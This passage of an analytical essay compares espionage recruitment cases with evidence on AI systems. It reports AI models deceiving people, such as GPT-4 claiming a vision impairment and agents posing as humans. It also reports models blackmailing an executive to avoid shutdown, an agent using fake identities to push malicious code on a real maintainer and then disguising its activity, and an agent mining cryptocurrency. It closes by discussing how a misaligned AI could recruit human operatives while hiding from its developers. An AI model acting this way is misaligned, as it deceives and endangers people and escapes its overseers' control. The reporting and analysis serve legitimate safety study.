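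A sting like this works best against volunteers, who have no handler yet and can't easily tell a real one from a false one. Brian Orr, a civilian engineer who had worked on the network that controls American military satellites, kept technical data when he lost his access in 2011. He sold it for $5,000 to an undercover FBI agent who he thought represented China.

A defector can expose an agent who has made no mistakes. In August 1985, the KGB colonel Vitaly Yurchenko told the CIA that he had seen cables about a former CIA employee called "Robert". The agency identified "Robert" as Edward Lee Howard, whom it had dismissed two years earlier. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), the FBI confronted Howard in September. Two days later he evaded surveillance and fled to Helsinki. He eventually settled in the Soviet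 Union.

The table shows how long the spies in Herbig's data lasted, by the period in which they began.

| Length of spying | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 |
| Less than one year | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| One to five years | 23 | 16 | 22 |
| Five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 |

Herbig calls it heartening that the share who spied for five years or more fell from 37% to 26% to 18% across the three groups, but the first drop came entirely from amateurs who never passed information. Among spies who did pass information, 40% of the first group and 42% of the second lasted at least five years. The share fell to 25% in the most recent group, but that figure is the least reliable because it leaves out anyone who was still undetected, and a person who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015.

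### Aldrich Ames

On June 13, 1985, Ames gave a Soviet diplomat, Sergey Chuvakhin, documents that identified more than ten of the most valuable CIA and FBI sources on the Soviet Union. The KGB soon began arresting them. By the autumn of 1986, the CIA knew that as many as 30 operations had been exposed or were in trouble. The Soviet authorities executed at least ten of the people Ames had betrayed.

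A service with a spy inside the CIA would normally avoid arresting everyone he named, because so many losses at once suggest a leak. In 1985 the KGB made the arrests anyway. Ames's handlers told him they regretted the danger this put him in, but said the political leadership felt it had little choice. Ehrman (2009) argues in *What are We Talking About When We Talk about Counterintelligence?* that nobody can predict how a service will behave without understanding the political system around it, and the KGB's behavior is a good example.

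Howard seemed to explain the losses at first, but by the end of 1985 CIA officers could see that he had known nothing about several of the arrested sources. They tested whether the KGB was reading their communications. A senior official reviewed the cases and found a separate weakness in each one. In 1987 investigators spent months investigating whether Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard, had let the KGB into the American embassy in Moscow, but he had not.

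The KGB added to the confusion. It spread word among its own staff that Howard was to blame, and had one arrested source contact someone in the United States as if he were still free. In June 1988 a KGB officer told the CIA that careless work by the sources or their case officers had caused five of the losses. The CIA took about two years to analyze that story.

Meanwhile, very few people were looking for a traitor. The CIA's team had four members and drew up no formal list of suspects. An FBI team found that as many as 250 employees in the bureau's Washington field office probably knew about the two sources the bureau had lost, but it did not check whether any of them had sudden wealth or unreported Soviet contacts. In 1987 the team reported that it had found no evidence of a current spy in the FBI, although Robert Hanssen, who also betrayed some of Ames's victims, worked for the bureau.

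In November 1989 a colleague told the CIA's counterintelligence staff that Ames had little money before his posting to Rome and now owned an expensive house. The colleague also knew that Ames's wife did not come from a rich family. The only investigator on the case found three large cash transactions and no mortgage. He then left for a two-month training course, and afterwards his superiors sent him to Europe to follow other leads.

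Ames's explanation for his spending, that his wife was rich, could have been true. An earlier suspect in the same division had also spent far more than a CIA salary, and that money had come from a spouse's inheritance. In April 1991 Ames passed a polygraph test in the second session. That July a CIA officer in Bogotá, relying on very little information, reported that the family of Ames's wife was prominent and financially stable, and the inquiry stopped again.

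A joint CIA and FBI unit, formed in 1991, finally narrowed the search by listing 198 CIA employees who had known about the lost cases and picking 29 for closer attention, partly on instinct. One investigator built a detailed chronology of Ames's activities, and in 1992 the unit obtained his bank and credit card records. The dates of large cash deposits matched those of his meetings with Chuvakhin. Ames had permission to meet the diplomat, and his money might have come from his wife, but the matching dates were very hard to explain innocently.

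The Department of Justice Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997) found that all this evidence had been available by 1987 or 1988. Only about 40 CIA employees had known about all the lost sources, and the review concludes that Ames would probably have come under suspicion if the two agencies had investigated together at the time. This judgment benefits from hindsight, but checking the finances of 40 people would have been little work compared with the months spent on the Marine guard.

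### Venona

The Soviet telegrams that American codebreakers called Venona exposed far more people than Ames did, and none of those people had made the mistake that exposed them. The codebreakers began work on February 1, 1943, using messages that the US Army had been collecting since 1939, according to Robert Benson's history of the program for the National Security Agency.

Soviet clerks used a codebook to turn each message into numbers, then added random digits from a one-time pad that only the sender and recipient had. If clerks use each page only once, an eavesdropper can't work out the message, because every message of the same length is equally possible. But the Soviet cryptographic center printed some pages twice. Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, suggests the center was probably under pressure as the German army approached Moscow. It distributed the duplicates cleverly enough that the clerks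 using them did not notice.

A small example shows why this was disastrous. Suppose one clerk sends 2718 and another sends 4051, and both add the key 5394, digit by digit and without carrying. The telegrams read 7002 and 9345. An analyst who subtracts one telegram from the other, again digit by digit and without borrowing, gets:

**9345 − 7002 = 2343 = 4051 − 2718**

The key has cancelled out, so she has the difference between the two coded messages. She can test a guess at part of one by calculating the matching part of the other and checking whether it makes sense. She still has to reconstruct the codebook, which takes years.

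About 2,900 messages sent between 1940 and 1948 shared the flaw, according to ClearanceJobs. The codebreakers' success rate with cables from the NKVD, the KGB's predecessor, was 1.8% for 1942, 15% for 1943, 49% for 1944 and 1.5% for 1945, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Venona project*, which attributes the figures to the National Security Agency. An agent's safety therefore depended largely on when his handlers had written about him.

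One of the first cables that the Americans decrypted, sent from New York in 1944, showed that the Soviet Union had spies in the atomic bomb project. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr identified 349 American citizens, immigrants and permanent residents in the cables, according to Barnes & Noble's description of their book. Some of those people had never met, but keeping them apart did not protect them because they appeared in the same cables. Encrypting later cables with better one-time pads could not protect them either, because the Americans already had the old ones.

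### The CIA's websites in Iran and China

The CIA made a comparable mistake when it used hundreds of ordinary-looking websites to communicate secretly with its agents. An agent who opened a supposed soccer site, for example, could use a hidden application to write to his handlers. The sites had too much in common, so using many of them did not protect the network the way dividing it into cells would have.

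Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found 885 websites that it attributed to the CIA with "high confidence", according to its *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* (2022). The researchers started with one site that the news agency Reuters had found, then used old internet scans and archived pages to find the others. Many had similar hidden code, and some had neighboring internet addresses registered to apparently fictitious American companies. The researchers thought a "motivated amateur sleuth" could have mapped the network while it was running. The CIA used the sites between 2004 and 2013, according to the IET, a British engineering institution.

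The harm to sources is much less certain, because the evidence for it comes from press reports. In 2018 Jenna McLaughlin and Zach Dorfman reported for Yahoo News that Iran and China had broken into the system around 2011, and that more than two dozen sources died in China in 2011 and 2012. Risky Business, a cybersecurity newsletter, dates the losses in the two countries from 2009 to 2013. Reuters found an Iranian who had used the soccer site and spent seven years in prison. Citizen Lab, summarizing the Reuters report, wrote that Iran's discovery of the network "may have led" to his capture.

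Some accounts drop these qualifications. The Washington Examiner's *CIA websites’ shortcomings resulted in dozens of deaths, research finds* presents the deaths as a research finding, but Citizen Lab was only repeating what Yahoo News had reported. Citizen Lab showed that finding one site would have made it easy to find the others, but not how Iran or China found the first site or which agents they caught this way. A human source may also explain some of the losses in China. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to spy for Beijing. The Ames case is a reason not to assume that all the losses had one cause.

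### From one arrest to the next

Investigators who have caught one person look for his contacts by questioning him and searching his belongings. Venona led investigators to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, and he confessed in Britain in January 1950. He helped the FBI identify his courier, Harry Gold. Gold's confession led to David Greenglass, a machinist at the Los Alamos laboratory, who named his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg. The FBI arrested Rosenberg that July. Gold had served both Fuchs and Greenglass, which connected two sources who could otherwise have stayed separate.

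Identifying one person can also take evidence from two unrelated arrests. A search of the London home of Babar Ahmad, who ran a jihadist website, found a disk with the planned movements of a US Navy battle group. In December 2006 the FBI arrested Derrick Shareef in Illinois over a plan to attack a shopping mall. Shareef said that his former roommate, Hassan Abujihaad, had burst into tears at the news of Ahmad's arrest in 2004 and destroyed his videos and e-mails. Abujihaad had been a Navy signalman, and investigators also had e-mails between him and the website. They arrested him in March 2007, and a judge later sentenced him to ten years for disclosing classified information.

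The FBI sometimes waits to arrest a spy even after it is confident that it has found him. It opened its full investigation of Ames in 1993 but let him keep working until February 1994. It tapped his telephone, put a tracking device in his car and searched his trash, where agents found a torn note about a meeting in Bogotá. The FBI gained much stronger evidence by waiting, though it never caught him with a handler.

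The delay was risky because a change in the CIA's computers that autumn gave Ames access to more classified files. He had no personal meeting with his handlers after early November, so he could not pass this new material on. The FBI finally acted because the CIA was about to send him to a conference in Moscow and could not postpone the trip again without alerting him. Howard's escape had shown that a suspect could flee if investigators confronted him before they were ready to arrest him.

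A service may also leave an agent alone to protect the way it found him. American prosecutors never charged Theodore Hall, another atomic spy who appeared in the Venona cables, probably because a trial would have revealed that the United States was reading the cables. A service can also use a known agent for deception, as MI5 did with the German spies in Britain.

### Cameras, phones and payment records

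The records that exposed Ames lay unexamined for years, and people now leave many more such records. In February 2003 a CIA team seized an Egyptian cleric known as Abu Omar on a street in Milan. Italian investigators later worked out which mobile phones had been active nearby and traced them to hotel bookings and credit cards. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence. The police could work back from the place and time of the abduction to the people involved, without anyone having followed the team at the time.

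Spies increasingly prepare their material as electronic files, but they still often deliver it in person. In Herbig's data, electronic files rose from 3% of the known methods of preparing information for delivery in the first period to 28% after 1990, while meetings in person still made up 57% of the known methods of handing it over. A spy who sends nothing suspicious online may therefore still create a record by traveling to see his handler. The real share of meetings could be higher or lower, since in many cases it is not known how the information changed hands.

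A case officer who meets an agent may now expose the agent to a criminal group as well as to a government. The US Justice Department's inspector general reported in a 2025 audit that a hacker working for a Mexican drug cartel watched the American embassy in Mexico City in 2018. The hacker picked out an FBI official, obtained his call and location records, and used the city's cameras to see whom he met. According to an FBI agent on the case, the cartel used the information to intimidate and sometimes kill potential sources.

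These records are less useful for finding whoever gave the orders. Cameras and a car registration helped the British police identify the men who burned the Leyton warehouse, but they could not show who had written to Dylan Earl from Russia. Professional officers have fingerprints on file and careers to protect, so pervasive surveillance may give intelligence services another reason to send a stranger who knows very little. Records also help only if somebody examines them, and the FBI and CIA could have compared Ames's deposits with his lunches five years earlier than they did.

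### Warning people before they are recruited

In September 2025, Germany launched a campaign with the slogan "Don't Become a Disposable Agent". Schuurman found that Russia uses many of these agents more than once, but "disposable" still suits a warning because it conveys that the people offering a possible recruit money will not protect him.

The campaign might help someone like the Leyton arsonists, who did not know they were working for Russia, recognize an offer as Russian recruitment. For someone who already knows a job is criminal and wants the money, the more useful information may be that recruiters often fail to pay.

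It is unclear whether the campaign has changed anyone's behavior. If a young man sees the slogan and ignores an offer on Telegram, there is no record of it. Germany's count of suspected sabotage attempts for 2025 can't answer the question either, because most of that year had passed before the campaign began. If more people now report offers, the warning may be working, or Russia may be making more offers. A fair test would compare similar towns or age groups that had seen different amounts of the advertising.

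Offers of leniency are aimed at people who have already agreed to spy. German law lets a court reduce or waive the punishment of someone who voluntarily stops working for a foreign intelligence service and tells the authorities what he knows. This should weaken a handler's hold on a recruit who regrets his first job, because a threat to expose him is much less effective if he can safely confess. Charney hoped that longer-serving spies would respond to such an offer too.

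Confessions account for only 24 of the 258 known instances of detection in Herbig's data, about 9%. The data do not separate people who came forward from those who confessed under questioning, so they cannot be used to estimate how many spies would accept an offer of leniency. Recruits would also have to believe that the authorities would keep their word. Oleg Antipov went to the FSB himself after the Crimean bridge explosion and still received a life sentence.

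## What AI systems have done in hiring, persuading and pressuring people

The recruiters in the cases described so far were people, even where the recruit's first contact was with an automated menu on Telegram. AI systems have also hired strangers, won their trust and tried to pressure them, though in most of these cases a person had told the system to do it.

### Hiring strangers

In early 2023, before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In one test, described in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote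 that it should hide being a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

ARC's researchers set that goal, and a person operated the browser for the model and gave it hints. They did not tell it to lie, so the excuse was the only part of the episode that came from the model. ARC also concluded that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at copying themselves and surviving without help.

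By 2026, AI models could hire people online without a researcher operating the website for them. RentAHuman.ai, which opened that February, lets AI agents post jobs for people directly, and within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 offers publicly visible on February 20. Of these, 204 came through the ordinary website and 99 through programmatic channels, which let a program post an offer without using the web page. Some of the 99 used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. The median pay was $25 per worker.

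The two researchers labeled the offers independently and found six kinds of abuse.

| Kind of abuse | Offers | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and checking facts | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library and sending the answers to a program |
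| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Registering at a cryptocurrency exchange through somebody's link |

Four of the six kinds cost less than the $25 median for all offers on the site. The share of abusive offers is less certain, at roughly 11% to 17%, because the table adds up to 35 but Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 when they test simple screening rules later in the paper. Some offers also count as abuse only on a suspicious reading, such as a request to photograph a glacier with location data attached. The paper puts that request in the reconnaissance group, along with one to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them.

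People were willing to apply for questionable work. An offer of $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, which the researchers regard as recruitment of money mules, drew 35 applications. Far fewer people were hired. The paper's figures on this are also inconsistent, but they all imply that fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places on offer had been filled. One of the researchers took up an offer to follow an Instagram page, sent proof and never heard back. The data therefore mainly show what posters wanted and what workers would consider doing.

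A programmatic post does not prove that an autonomous AI wrote it. The busiest MCP account posted 20 offers, typically 28 seconds apart, and another poster told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer. These are good signs of automation, but a person running a short script would leave the same traces. One MCP account advertised for someone to design a robot shell with the words "I need a body", but anyone could have written that as a joke.

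The most interesting account was named "Cursor Agent", apparently after a programmer's coding assistant, and posted seven jobs in software and design. The assistant may have hired help without the programmer's knowledge, though the researchers can't rule out that a person was behind it. Even if nobody approved the jobs, the assistant would have been working toward a goal the programmer had given it.

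Workers on the site cannot reliably find out who is hiring them. The site labels each poster, but 300 of the 303 offers carried the label "human", including all 99 from programmatic channels. The label misleads workers without the poster having to say anything, whereas a false-flag recruiter has to invent a principal and keep up the story. Workers also see only the task, so someone paid $10 to phone a library cannot know whether the answers will be used to correct a directory or plan a burglary.

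### Winning trust over a week of messages

Romance-baiting scammers befriend or court their victims by text for weeks, then steer them into fake investments. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and building trust. This work is repetitive, scripted and done in writing, so the researchers wanted to know whether a language model could do it.

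The study's volunteers came mostly from a university community, and 22 completed it. For a week, each exchanged WhatsApp messages for at least 15 minutes a day with two partners: a person with six hours of training in the scammers' methods and a program built mainly on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program added typing delays and small mistakes, remembered earlier conversations and sometimes messaged first. The volunteers thought the study was about how people form relationships online and did not know that one partner was a program.

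On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten of the 22 volunteers (46%) did so for the AI, and about four (18%) did so for the person. The volunteers also rated the AI higher on emotional trust and connection, and one called its company "almost addictive". They sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI.

The researchers chose the goal, the deception and the final request, so the AI was used as a tool throughout. The comparison was also a little uneven, because the AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, each with a different excuse. The human partners were university staff who chatted as part of their regular work, while real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. The group was small, and a difference of about six people could easily shrink in a larger one.

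The experiment gives stronger evidence that an AI can pass as a person for a week. Some volunteers had doubts, but nearly all of them dismissed those doubts. One asked the AI whether it was using AI to answer, and was satisfied when it said it was typing between work projects. The exchange with the TaskRabbit worker was similar, but here the researchers had instructed the model to hide that it was an AI. Under that instruction, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic never admitted to being an AI, although the researchers asked each of them five different questions 20 times.

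In real scam operations, people still handle the money. Everyone interviewed said that senior specialists take over once the victim trusts the scammer, because a mistake at that point can waste weeks of work. The specialists have to improvise and respond to resistance. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages, but none described a fully automated scam. One reason was that trafficked workers still cost less than the models.

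At least one criminal group has since automated more of the early conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that used advertisements to reach men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, where human workers and automated replies kept them talking. A "mentor" then pressed them to pay for a series of tasks. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI could not verify this.

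### Persuasion and donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of persuasion, with 18,978 conversations. AI systems shifted people's opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than elite competitive debaters did. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to the fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than that same comparison group.

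In the policy debates, the AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it made, about 37 in each conversation. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. An AI recruiter pretending to be human would also have to write this way. The program in the romance-scam study did, and still won more trust than the people did, so constant attention may matter more than facts when the aim is friendship.

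The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation study, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months. To hold on to an insider for years, an AI handler would therefore have to keep talking to him.

Both studies are very different from recruitment for crime or betrayal. The volunteers who installed an app thought they were doing a friend a small favor, and the donors gave away pennies they had just received. None of them risked prison, deceived an employer or had to keep a secret from a spouse. The researchers had also paid them to have the conversations. The fundraising result is probably even less like recruitment than the app result, since most people already think it is right to give to a children's charity.

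Real romance scams are a better guide to how much people will risk for someone they know only through messages, because victims hand over their savings. Those victims have mostly dealt with human scammers, at least at the end. The experiments make it plausible that AI could do most of the work before that point, which in spy recruitment would be the months spent developing the target. Nobody has published a test of whether an AI can then make the dangerous request and get the person to agree.

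### Blackmail at an invented company

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from several developers. In the best-known experiment, a model with the goal of promoting American competitiveness managed email for an invented company. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

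Anthropic's researchers gave the model its goal and wrote the emails so that it had an obvious hold over the executive and few other ways to stop the shutdown, but they did not suggest blackmail. A real office would offer more choices and much more irrelevant email. In another version, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in about 7% of runs where it concluded that it was being tested. Anthropic said it knew of no such behavior in real use.

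Anthropic has reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has refrained from blackmail in this test. The improvement may well be real, but newer models also remark more often that they seem to be in a test, and the scenario is now famous. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave in a situation nobody has written about.

The blackmail in these experiments was also much simpler than coercing a spy. The model wanted the executive to cancel one decision, which he could have done with a short email, whereas John Vassall's Soviet handlers had to keep him working for seven years. The experiments show that models have resorted to threats, but not whether a model could control anyone with threats for long.

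### Pressure on a real software maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pressured a real person without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a hacking exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. It had given them open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes what the agent did over the following days.

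The agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Anyone can read the project's code and propose changes, but one of the maintainers who look after it must approve each change. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

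It also sent messages and files to other people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One member of the public was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment where it could do no damage. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

This episode comes closest to what Bostrom and Karnofsky had in mind. Like an insider, the maintainer had access that the agent lacked. The agent looked for the right person, hid its identity and asked for something specific. A maintainer who agreed would have become an operative without knowing it. The agent used several invented people to press for the same answer, which is a crude form of what Burkett calls social proof. However, it made its request within days and did nothing to build a relationship first. It also asked the maintainer to skip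 the check that maintainers are there to make.

AISI staff had set the agent the overall goal of solving the challenge. They did not tell it to deceive anyone, but they also did not tell it to leave real people alone, because they had not thought this necessary. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. But agents in some runs behaved this way even with correct instructions, so faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation.

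It is also uncertain how far the agent recognized that the maintainer was real, according to a passage from AISI's technical report that Simon Willison quotes on his blog. If the agent took the maintainer for part of the exercise, the incident is weaker evidence of a willingness to deceive people, though the maintainer would have faced the same pressure either way.

AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs. That rate of about one in five needs careful interpretation because the nine runs were not independent. Most of the behavior came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent left public messages inviting others to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

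The incident weakens the reassurance from the blackmail test. Anthropic's models had stopped blackmailing invented executives by the time of Haiku 4.5, but Mythos 5, which came out well after it, put pressure on a real person in a situation that its developers had not written. A Mythos 5 agent without the open internet or the confusing prompt might not have done so.

### What OpenAI has reported about states

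OpenAI's February 2026 report on accounts it has banned describes a small group, probably in mainland China, that used ChatGPT to draft emails from a Hong Kong firm called Nimbus Hub Consulting. The emails invited American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. The group flattered each recipient, stayed vague about the work and tried to move the conversation quickly to a video call. One user wanted help installing live face-swapping software.

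Dickson Yeo had used a fake consulting firm and paid reports in much the same way in 2018. ChatGPT made the emails quicker to write and more fluent, but people chose the targets, invented the firm and planned to conduct the calls. OpenAI thought the approach resembled that of a foreign intelligence service and said it might have been a recruitment attempt. The company could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails, and it found no evidence of a reply.

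It is often unclear whether such users work for a spy service. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), an American research institute, argued that the China-linked users in an earlier OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), were probably contractors, partly because some had little expertise and used the models to write promotional material for their likely client, the Chinese government. The same OpenAI report covered accounts whose activity resembled North Korean schemes to get remote computing jobs under false pretenses. Some of these users may also have been contractors, hired to fill in applications and operate equipment, including in the United States. If so, the schemes used the models for writing but still paid people to do the physical work.

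On October 8, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Russian operators running a fake research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, had recruited local employees to interview experts and write reports. OpenAI believes these employees did not know they were working for Russians. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA (unrelated to the American research organization) reported the case in *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

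This was false-flag recruitment in which the operators posed as an ordinary employer, and AI played a modest part in it. The deceived employees produced most of the institute's original content, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT*. The operators seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one report, they said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement had sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian news outlet had reported one of these events.

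Other claims in the reports are less trustworthy because, according to CNA, the operators also asked the model to find incidents they had no part in but could take credit for. Abwehr officers once defended their doubtful agents to Berlin for similar reasons. A chatbot makes such false claims easier to write, but using one also left OpenAI with a record of them.

An Iranian operation, which OpenAI thought looked like the work of a hired commercial firm, used ChatGPT to polish articles and the emails offering them to editors. About a dozen outlets published almost 100 of these articles under the names of seven invented journalists. By publishing them, the editors did what a hidden principal wanted. They probably had little reason to look closely, since they were offered finished articles and risked only embarrassment.

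These disclosures cover only people who used an American company's service. In February 2026, OpenAI described a banned user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on secret campaigns against critics of the government. The campaigns employed hundreds of people, some of whom impersonated American officials to intimidate critics. The operators also ran AI models on their own computers, where no outside company could monitor them. ChatGPT had refused to help this user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later reports suggest that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help.

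## How far the espionage record applies to an AI with human operatives

A misaligned AI that needed human help would have to go through much the same steps as a case officer, but without a headquarters like the one that pays her agents, checks their reports and brings her home if something goes wrong. The AI's developers would probably switch it off if they learned what it was doing.

### Finding and assessing people

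AI would probably change spotting more than any other stage, because a program can read far more professional profiles, posts and leaked records than a person can. SCSP expects such programs to rank possible agents by suitability, access and motivation. Dickson Yeo used a fake consulting firm and a job advertisement to collect 400 résumés, and a program could sort a much longer list in minutes.

People who would betray a secret are rare, so a longer list of possible recruits is not necessarily better. Even a fairly accurate program would pick out far more of the wrong people than the right ones, as a polygraph does when it is used to screen employees for spies, and any of the wrong people could report the approach. Case officers have the same problem, which is one reason they spend months assessing someone before asking for anything important.

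Scammers already assess people by text message. Gressel and colleagues found that workers in romance-baiting operations ask early on about a target's job, family and investments, and drop people who have little money, keep expressing doubts or rarely reply. This screening finds lonely and trusting people, but is much less useful for checking whether a man who says he works at a laboratory really does. People who recruit saboteurs for Russia check very little, since a false volunteer can do them almost no harm. An AI hiding from its developers would be at greater risk, because a single undercover researcher could reveal that it was recruiting at all.

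### Can software win the trust behind betrayal?

SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* predicts that AI could develop hundreds of possible agents at once, but it also says an algorithm cannot build the trust behind betrayal. Alongside the prediction about scale, SCSP describes how a program might keep up friendly small talk for months and never forget a detail if technology were the only limit. Its claim about trust relies on professional opinion, including a speech in which Richard Moore, then head of MI6, called the bond between two people who confide in each other "uniquely stubbornly human".

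An AI could plausibly handle many operatives at once. The Cambodian scam that OpenAI described seems to have dealt with hundreds of targets at once, though human workers helped. It is less certain that an AI would remember everything about each operative. The program in Gressel and colleagues' experiment worked from daily summaries and the last 20 messages, so it could easily have lost a detail from earlier in the week, although newer models can take in much more text.

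SCSP thinks software can hold hundreds of conversations with targets but cannot build trust with them. It reconciles these claims by having software start the relationship and a human officer take it over. This works only if the target's trust passes from the software's invented persona to the officer, in which case the software has built much of the trust that SCSP thinks it cannot build. If the trust doesn't pass to the officer, the ability to hold hundreds of conversations is much less useful than it sounds.

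Experiments give some support to the view that software can build trust. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students exchange written answers to set questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. Some students received answers from real people, while others received answers from PaLM 2, a Google language model playing invented students. The students then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of overlapping circles.

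When the questions were personal and participants thought their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI (an average of 4.48 out of 9) than to people (3.85). The AI's answers contained more about the self, emotions and relationships, and participants felt closer to partners who revealed more. All the AI's personal stories were invented. Small-talk questions produced no clear difference. Telling participants that their partner was an AI lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, averaged over actual human and AI partners.

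Kleinert and colleagues prepared all the answers in advance, so neither kind of partner could respond to anything the participant said. That may have held back people who make friends by listening. The study also measured closeness rather than trust. The researchers had planned to measure trust with a money game, but almost half the participants sent the largest amount allowed, so the results were of little use for comparing partners.

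These results and the week of messages in Gressel and colleagues' study are good evidence that software can make people feel close to it, but they don't show that someone who feels this way would commit a serious crime. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a case with much higher stakes. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told an AI companion he had created on the app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen. The companion encouraged him, and he was later caught on royal grounds with a crossbow. According to Krook, the judge found that the encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. But Chail was mentally ill and the plan was his own, so he was more like a volunteer than someone a recruiter had won over.

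SCSP also suggests that agents may want meetings because a person risking his life may need direct human contact, and encrypted messages may not meet that need. Tolkachev preferred meetings, but SCSP points out that cameras and stored records have made them much more dangerous since his time. Remote handling could therefore become the better choice for some agents even if it builds less trust.

An AI might still handle a determined volunteer like Robert Hanssen, who refused to meet his handlers. Talking an insider into spying is the harder case. An AI's ability to do that seems difficult to test ethically, because participants would have to believe they were risking prison for a partner they had never met.

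### Video calls and hired intermediaries

Video impersonation could make up for part of the missing contact. Gressel and colleagues' interviews from late 2024 onward show that scammers routinely use face-swapping software for short "verification" calls with victims. The caller is usually a real person whose face the software has replaced. SCSP imagines software that generates the entire case officer, who smiles and nods in real time.

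The earlier trust experiments suggest that a video call, with a live face and voice, could close much of the gap in trust between remote contact and meeting in person. But a call can't deliver cash or equipment, and it will become less convincing proof of the caller's identity as more people learn that faces can be faked.

An AI could instead hire an intermediary to take the insider to lunch. The intermediary would need considerable social skill, and people with that skill are much harder to find than people who can photograph a gate. The insider would probably grow attached to the intermediary rather than to the AI. The AI would also depend on the intermediary's account of every meeting, much as the Abwehr depended on GARBO for news of his invented sub-agents. The intermediary could make up an insider and keep the money, or sell real secrets to someone else.

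An intermediary can supply the personal contact that software lacks, but he brings back the problems of control and exposure that spy services have always had. He would be a witness who, if arrested, could identify the insider and show the police his instructions. A false flag would limit what he could reveal about his principal, but it would also limit what he could plausibly ask for. Hiring a second person to watch him would add another salary and another witness.

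### Paying operatives and checking their work

An AI with no money or accounts would have trouble hiring anyone. Krook notes that an AI agent can use a hiring platform only if a user gives it a credit card or login details. It can then message workers, fill in forms and pay them. An AI acting for its own ends would have to misuse that access, or earn or steal money. Krook cites an AI agent at Alibaba that hacked a server during training to mine cryptocurrency, though its task did not require this.

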